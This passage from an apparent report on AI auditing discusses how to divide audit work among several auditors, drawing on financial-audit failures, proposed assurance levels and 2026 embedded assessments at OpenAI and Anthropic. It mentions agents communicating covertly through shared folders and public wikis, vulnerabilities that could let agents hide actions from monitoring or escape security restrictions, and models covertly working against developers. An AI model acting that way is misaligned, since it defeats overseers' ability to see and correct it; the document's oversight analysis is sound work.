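Removing names from a summary doesn't always protect the people in it. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) explains how someone can combine releases that look anonymous on their own. Suppose Ana reports that her company flagged every customer from a certain small town for fraud, malware or harassment, and Ben reports that his company flagged every customer from that town for malware or spam. If Kim is from the town and has accounts at both companies, and both flagged her for the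 same reason, the reason must be malware. Ana and Ben should therefore check their summaries together before anyone else receives them.

### One small team with all the records

The alternative is to give all the logs to a few people whom all the companies trust. They could follow a lead immediately, without choosing an identifier beforehand or asking anyone to approve a new program. A company can impose strict conditions on such a team, including work on its premises and penalties for leaks.

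People whom everyone trusts are hard to find, though. OpenMined gives the example of a hospital and a bank that want to combine their data. An organisation that understands both industries well enough to protect the data probably does business in at least one of them, which gives it a conflict of interest. Each additional company makes the search harder. Rival AI developers would also worry about leaks to one another, because auditors would remember what they read. A single theft could expose all the records, and nobody outside the audit team would have the evidence to notice its mistakes.

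Within a single company, there is a strong case for a small team. The company already has all the records in one place, so the team adds only a few people who can see them, and the most important findings may depend on connections nobody could have specified in advance. Between rival companies, it makes more sense to start with a private intersection. If two lists of a million accounts share 300 customers, a cleared team can read the records of those 300 while the rest stay with each company. The team would still miss a customer who used different details at each company, so the auditors should also send it any cases that look like part of something larger.

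## Who answers for the whole when several auditors share the work?

If Ana, Ben and Chloe each find nothing wrong in their part of the logs, someone still has to decide whether the parts fit together, ask for whatever is missing, and sign the overall conclusion.

### Three ways to share an audit

A lead auditor can divide the work among subcontractors and answer for all of it. Several firms can instead form a consortium in which no firm is in charge. A third option is for independent teams to examine the same logs, so that readers can compare their conclusions.

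| | Lead with subcontractors | Consortium without a lead | Independent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work? | The lead | The members, by agreement | Nobody, because each team covers everything |
| Who may ask for more records? | The lead, including on a subcontractor's behalf | Each member, usually for its own part | Each team |
| Who resolves conflicting findings? | The lead | The members, or an arbitrator they agree on | Nobody has to, because each team can publish its own view |
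| Who signs? | The lead, for the whole | Each member for its part, or all members together | Each team, for the whole |

In the February audit, Ben might have a transcript in which an agent leaves a message in a shared folder, while Chloe has the one in which another agent reads it. A lead auditor who hears about Ben's unexplained message can tell Chloe to look for the reader. In a consortium, Ben would have to think to ask Chloe, and her contract would have to allow her to answer. Independent teams would each have both transcripts, but each team would have to read or sample all 12,000.

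When no single organisation has all the expertise needed, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium. They want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report, partly because responsibility can be diluted when several organisations work together. The lead should also see the results of security tests that the company ordered separately. Otherwise a conventional security firm might check for stolen passwords and an AI specialist for dangerous behaviour, while nobody checks whether an intruder could have tampered with the training data.

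A lead auditor can also be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial auditing. A signature is worth more if the lead had the right to see the subcontractors' evidence and question them about it.

Companies can organise their internal audits in the same way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a "co-sourced" arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company hires outside specialists. The executive proposes the audit plan, and the board approves it. This arrangement makes it easier to give each specialist only the access they need, but the executive is still an employee and so can't replace an outside lead.

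### What happened when accountants divided the work

Financial auditors have divided the audits of large companies among themselves for decades, sometimes with disastrous results. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated mainly through two banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands. Until 1987 Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, while Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank. In *The BCCI Affair*, their 1992 report to the US Senate, John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded that this division helped BCCI hide its frauds in the early years, because neither firm had the right to audit all of its operations. If a bad loan moved from one bank's books to the other's, each firm could see only one side of the transfer.

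Price Waterhouse then became the group's sole auditor, which removed the boundary between the two audits. It still took about four more years to stop the fraud. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991, after the firm had reported to the Bank of England that the fraud was widespread.

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in December 2003, did have a lead auditor. Italian law required the group to change its main auditor after a number of years, so Deloitte's Italian firm replaced Grant Thornton's in 1999. Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a finance company in the Cayman Islands. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint, Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged letter to approve its 2002 accounts. The letter confirmed a balance of about €3.95 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist.

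Deloitte had replaced Grant Thornton as the group's auditor and answered for its accounts, but Grant Thornton still audited Bonlat. A lead auditor who relies on another firm's conclusion also takes on any mistakes in it. Bonlat's reported bank balance was so large that Deloitte should have confirmed it directly with the bank.

The current international standard for audits of corporate groups, the revised ISA 600, puts this responsibility on the lead. It applies to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2023. The lead auditor has to:

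- decide where in the group the main risks of error or fraud lie, and what work each part needs;
- check that the other auditors are competent and independent, then direct and review their work;
- make sure that they report anything that matters to the group as a whole;
- judge whether all the evidence together supports the conclusion, and what follows if the company has restricted access to people or information.

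The lead's report normally does not mention the other auditors, because the lead is responsible for the whole opinion. American rules also allow the lead to divide responsibility with another firm. The lead then describes the other firm's role in the report and states how much of the company that firm audited.

An AI audit could use either approach, as long as the report is clear about which one. If Chloe's employer audits all the deployment logs and the lead accepts its conclusion unchecked, the lead should say so and give the share of the records involved.

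Some evidence also comes from joint audits, in which two firms sign one opinion. France requires them for companies that publish consolidated accounts. The two firms divide the work, review each other's part, and must disclose any difference of opinion in the report. Denmark had a similar requirement until 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that Danish joint audits were more expensive but not significantly better. They measured quality through unusual accounting adjustments, which are only an indirect sign of manipulation.

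Adding a second firm may also lead the first to put in less effort. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), Deng, Lu and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that pairing a large firm with a small one can produce weaker audit evidence, because one firm can rely on the other's work. These results concern firms that share one audit. They apply less well to teams that each examine everything and publish separately, since neither team can rely on the other.

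### What each assurance level expects of the logs

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 combine greater access to records with more demanding arrangements for sharing the work:

| Level | Access to logs | Who audits | What the audit can miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | No general access, only model outputs and a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
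| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, and records of computing use | Accredited organisations under a lead | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Detailed logs, with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several accredited auditors over several years, with a lead who can subcontract | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion, and tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
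| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure | Several independently selected teams, along with lead auditors and subcontractors | Entirely new ways of evading the checks, and unknown flaws in the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

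At level 2, the auditors assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company published a root hash of its logs before the auditors drew the samples, they could rely less on the second assumption without waiting for level 4.

Level 3 adds an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. This would help if the lead dismissed a subcontractor's warning, because someone outside the audit could still read it. Teams that all work from one log supplied by the company wouldn't meet the conditions for level 4, however carefully they were chosen.

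The forecast for level 2 was about when such audits would become possible, so it could be right even if nobody carried one out. But the reviews in the first half of 2026 fell short of level 2. The broadest was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies supplied their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. However, the assessment period lasted only four weeks, and level 2 requires months.

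Brundage and colleagues also made the level 2 date depend on standardised methods and better protection for trade secrets. In November 2026, OpenAI said there were still no standards for evaluations by outsiders working inside a company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Early 2027 now looks too soon for level 3. That level requires that auditors have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, have continuous access to internal messages about safety, and are paid by someone other than the company they audit. The newest arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet all of these conditions.

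### Outside researchers inside the companies

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. This was separate from the Hugging Face investigation, although the dates overlapped. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they had to use company devices that never left the premises.

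They found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, escape its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

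OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose where it had made redactions. In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, the investigators could state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader of the summary can't tell whether a subject is missing because it was unimportant, unexamined or redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

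In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but an open-ended delay would let the company decide when the public learns about the problem.

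OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving which employees they may interview |
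| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors have separate agreements and publish separate findings, and OpenAI is the only party to all four agreements. It therefore does some of a lead auditor's work, including negotiating who examines what, although it is the company being examined. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor, including very different amounts of time and access.

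The separate scopes leave gaps. METR's first phase covers only the largest training run, so a model could learn to deceive in a smaller one without METR seeing it. Transluce might find that OpenAI's tests for deception are weak, and Apollo might find the deception that those tests missed. They could connect the two findings only if they were free to share them and someone asked them to. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

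Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. Its staff will have access to a few models, selected alignment tests, safety documentation and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to disclose every such request, OpenAI's answer, and how a refusal affected the conclusions. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

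The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If all four assessors sent it their full reports, it would be well placed to notice contradictions and gaps. But a board committee can't serve as an independent lead auditor, because it is part of the organisation it would have to judge.

Apollo can likewise explain publicly what limits it worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that evidence is missing, though not what the employee said.

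Sydney Von Arx, one of the outsiders who discovered OpenAI agents communicating through public wikis, thinks the access is far too narrow. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Altman's promise is therefore still unfulfilled, though these pilots give outsiders much more access than a public product would.

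Anthropic went further on access in October, when it gave six METR researchers the same access as an employee, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Full access doesn't help much with records that nobody has time to read, but six people who can follow a lead anywhere may be very useful alongside auditors who read systematic samples.

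Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

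*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an auditor's independence from the company on a scale from 0 to 3. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if a party other than the company appoints and pays it, and it has an enforceable right of access. This level of independence is hard to achieve through voluntary agreements alone.

### Who can demand access

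The European Commission has the broadest powers of the authorities considered here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents and information from a model's provider and evaluate the model through a technical interface or with access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

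The experts would evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf, so the Commission would be the natural body to answer for the result. But the Act doesn't set out how to combine the findings of several experts who each examined different logs. It also doesn't require the outside auditors a company hires to appoint a lead.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking that they manage the most serious risks adequately, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that this places no direct obligation on an outside auditor. The code therefore leaves open who answers for an audit shared by several audit firms.

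Some people think the Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, contrary to Fortune's statement that high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, require an external assessment.

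American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to hire an assessor. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law assigns responsibility for a divided audit. Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028, which leaves time to decide who should answer for the whole audit when several firms take part.

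Authorities can also get records through investigations and lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records, as the news publishers did with ChatGPT conversations. A judge can settle disputes over access that an invited assessor might lose. But litigation is slow, and each side gathers evidence for its own case instead of giving an opinion on the whole company.

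The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of several AI companies, can also demand documents. The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to accept independent auditors, is voluntary. An auditor who gets access only through that promise can report that a company refused access but can't overrule the refusal.

### Should one auditor be in charge?

Some failures are easier to find when one person is responsible for finding them. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. An auditor who checked only the software or only the training would have had to guess what the other part was supposed to do. Someone responsible for the whole aircraft would have had reason to check whether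 the pilots knew what the software did.

A lead auditor also has a reason to investigate connections that no single contract covers. If OpenAI had given the Hugging Face message board to one firm and the transcripts to another, someone would have had to order the comparison that revealed the missing transcripts.

The lead auditor needs the right to ask for any record, a list of what each auditor received, and at least one record that spans the parts, such as the message board or the scheduler's list of jobs. It doesn't have to read or hold every record, and holding fewer limits what a thief could steal from it.

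On the other hand, a single lead can miss a problem, depend on the company for future work, or simply trust the wrong subcontractor. Independent teams protect against this only if they fail in different ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* borrows a formula from reliability engineering:

Share of faults missed = c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

Here *c* is the share of faults that all the auditors miss for the same reason, *q* is each auditor's chance of missing any other fault, and *k* is the number of auditors. Suppose 5% of faults are missing from the company's logs, which every auditor relies on, and each auditor independently misses 10% of the rest. One auditor would miss 14.5% of all faults, two would miss about 6%, and ten would still miss 5%.

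The second team therefore helps a great deal, but after that, money is better spent on different evidence than on more readers. The paper cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Human teams can also share blind spots, for example if they all trained at the same company or follow the same checklist.

Repeating everything is also expensive. If a complete audit costs $1 million, three independent teams each doing one would cost about $3 million. If a second team instead repeats only a tenth of the lead's work, the total might be about $1.1 million. The second team would miss most isolated faults in the other nine-tenths, but it could estimate how often the lead's auditors make mistakes.

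Most audits should probably have one accountable lead and a second team that checks part of the work. The second team should repeat the tests that the conclusion most depends on, along with a random sample of the others. A regulator or oversight body should choose and pay this team, because a lead that chose its own checkers could pick lenient ones.

The lead should not be able to suppress the second team's findings. Suppose the lead reports that agents failed at 2% of their tasks, and the second team finds 5% in the same transcripts. They should first compare their definitions, since one may have excluded tasks that the agents abandoned. If they still disagree, they should publish both figures with their reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for unresolved disputes between auditors and the company. An arbitrator could also help when auditors disagree with each other, but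 readers should still learn about the disagreement.

A lead auditor also needs legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than AI developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. They suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The fear of bankruptcy would be greatest for a lead auditor who answers for other firms' mistakes as well as its own.

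Such protection could also make auditors careless, so Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that can inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. In a divided audit, such a body could pick a few connections between parts and ask the lead to show who checked them.
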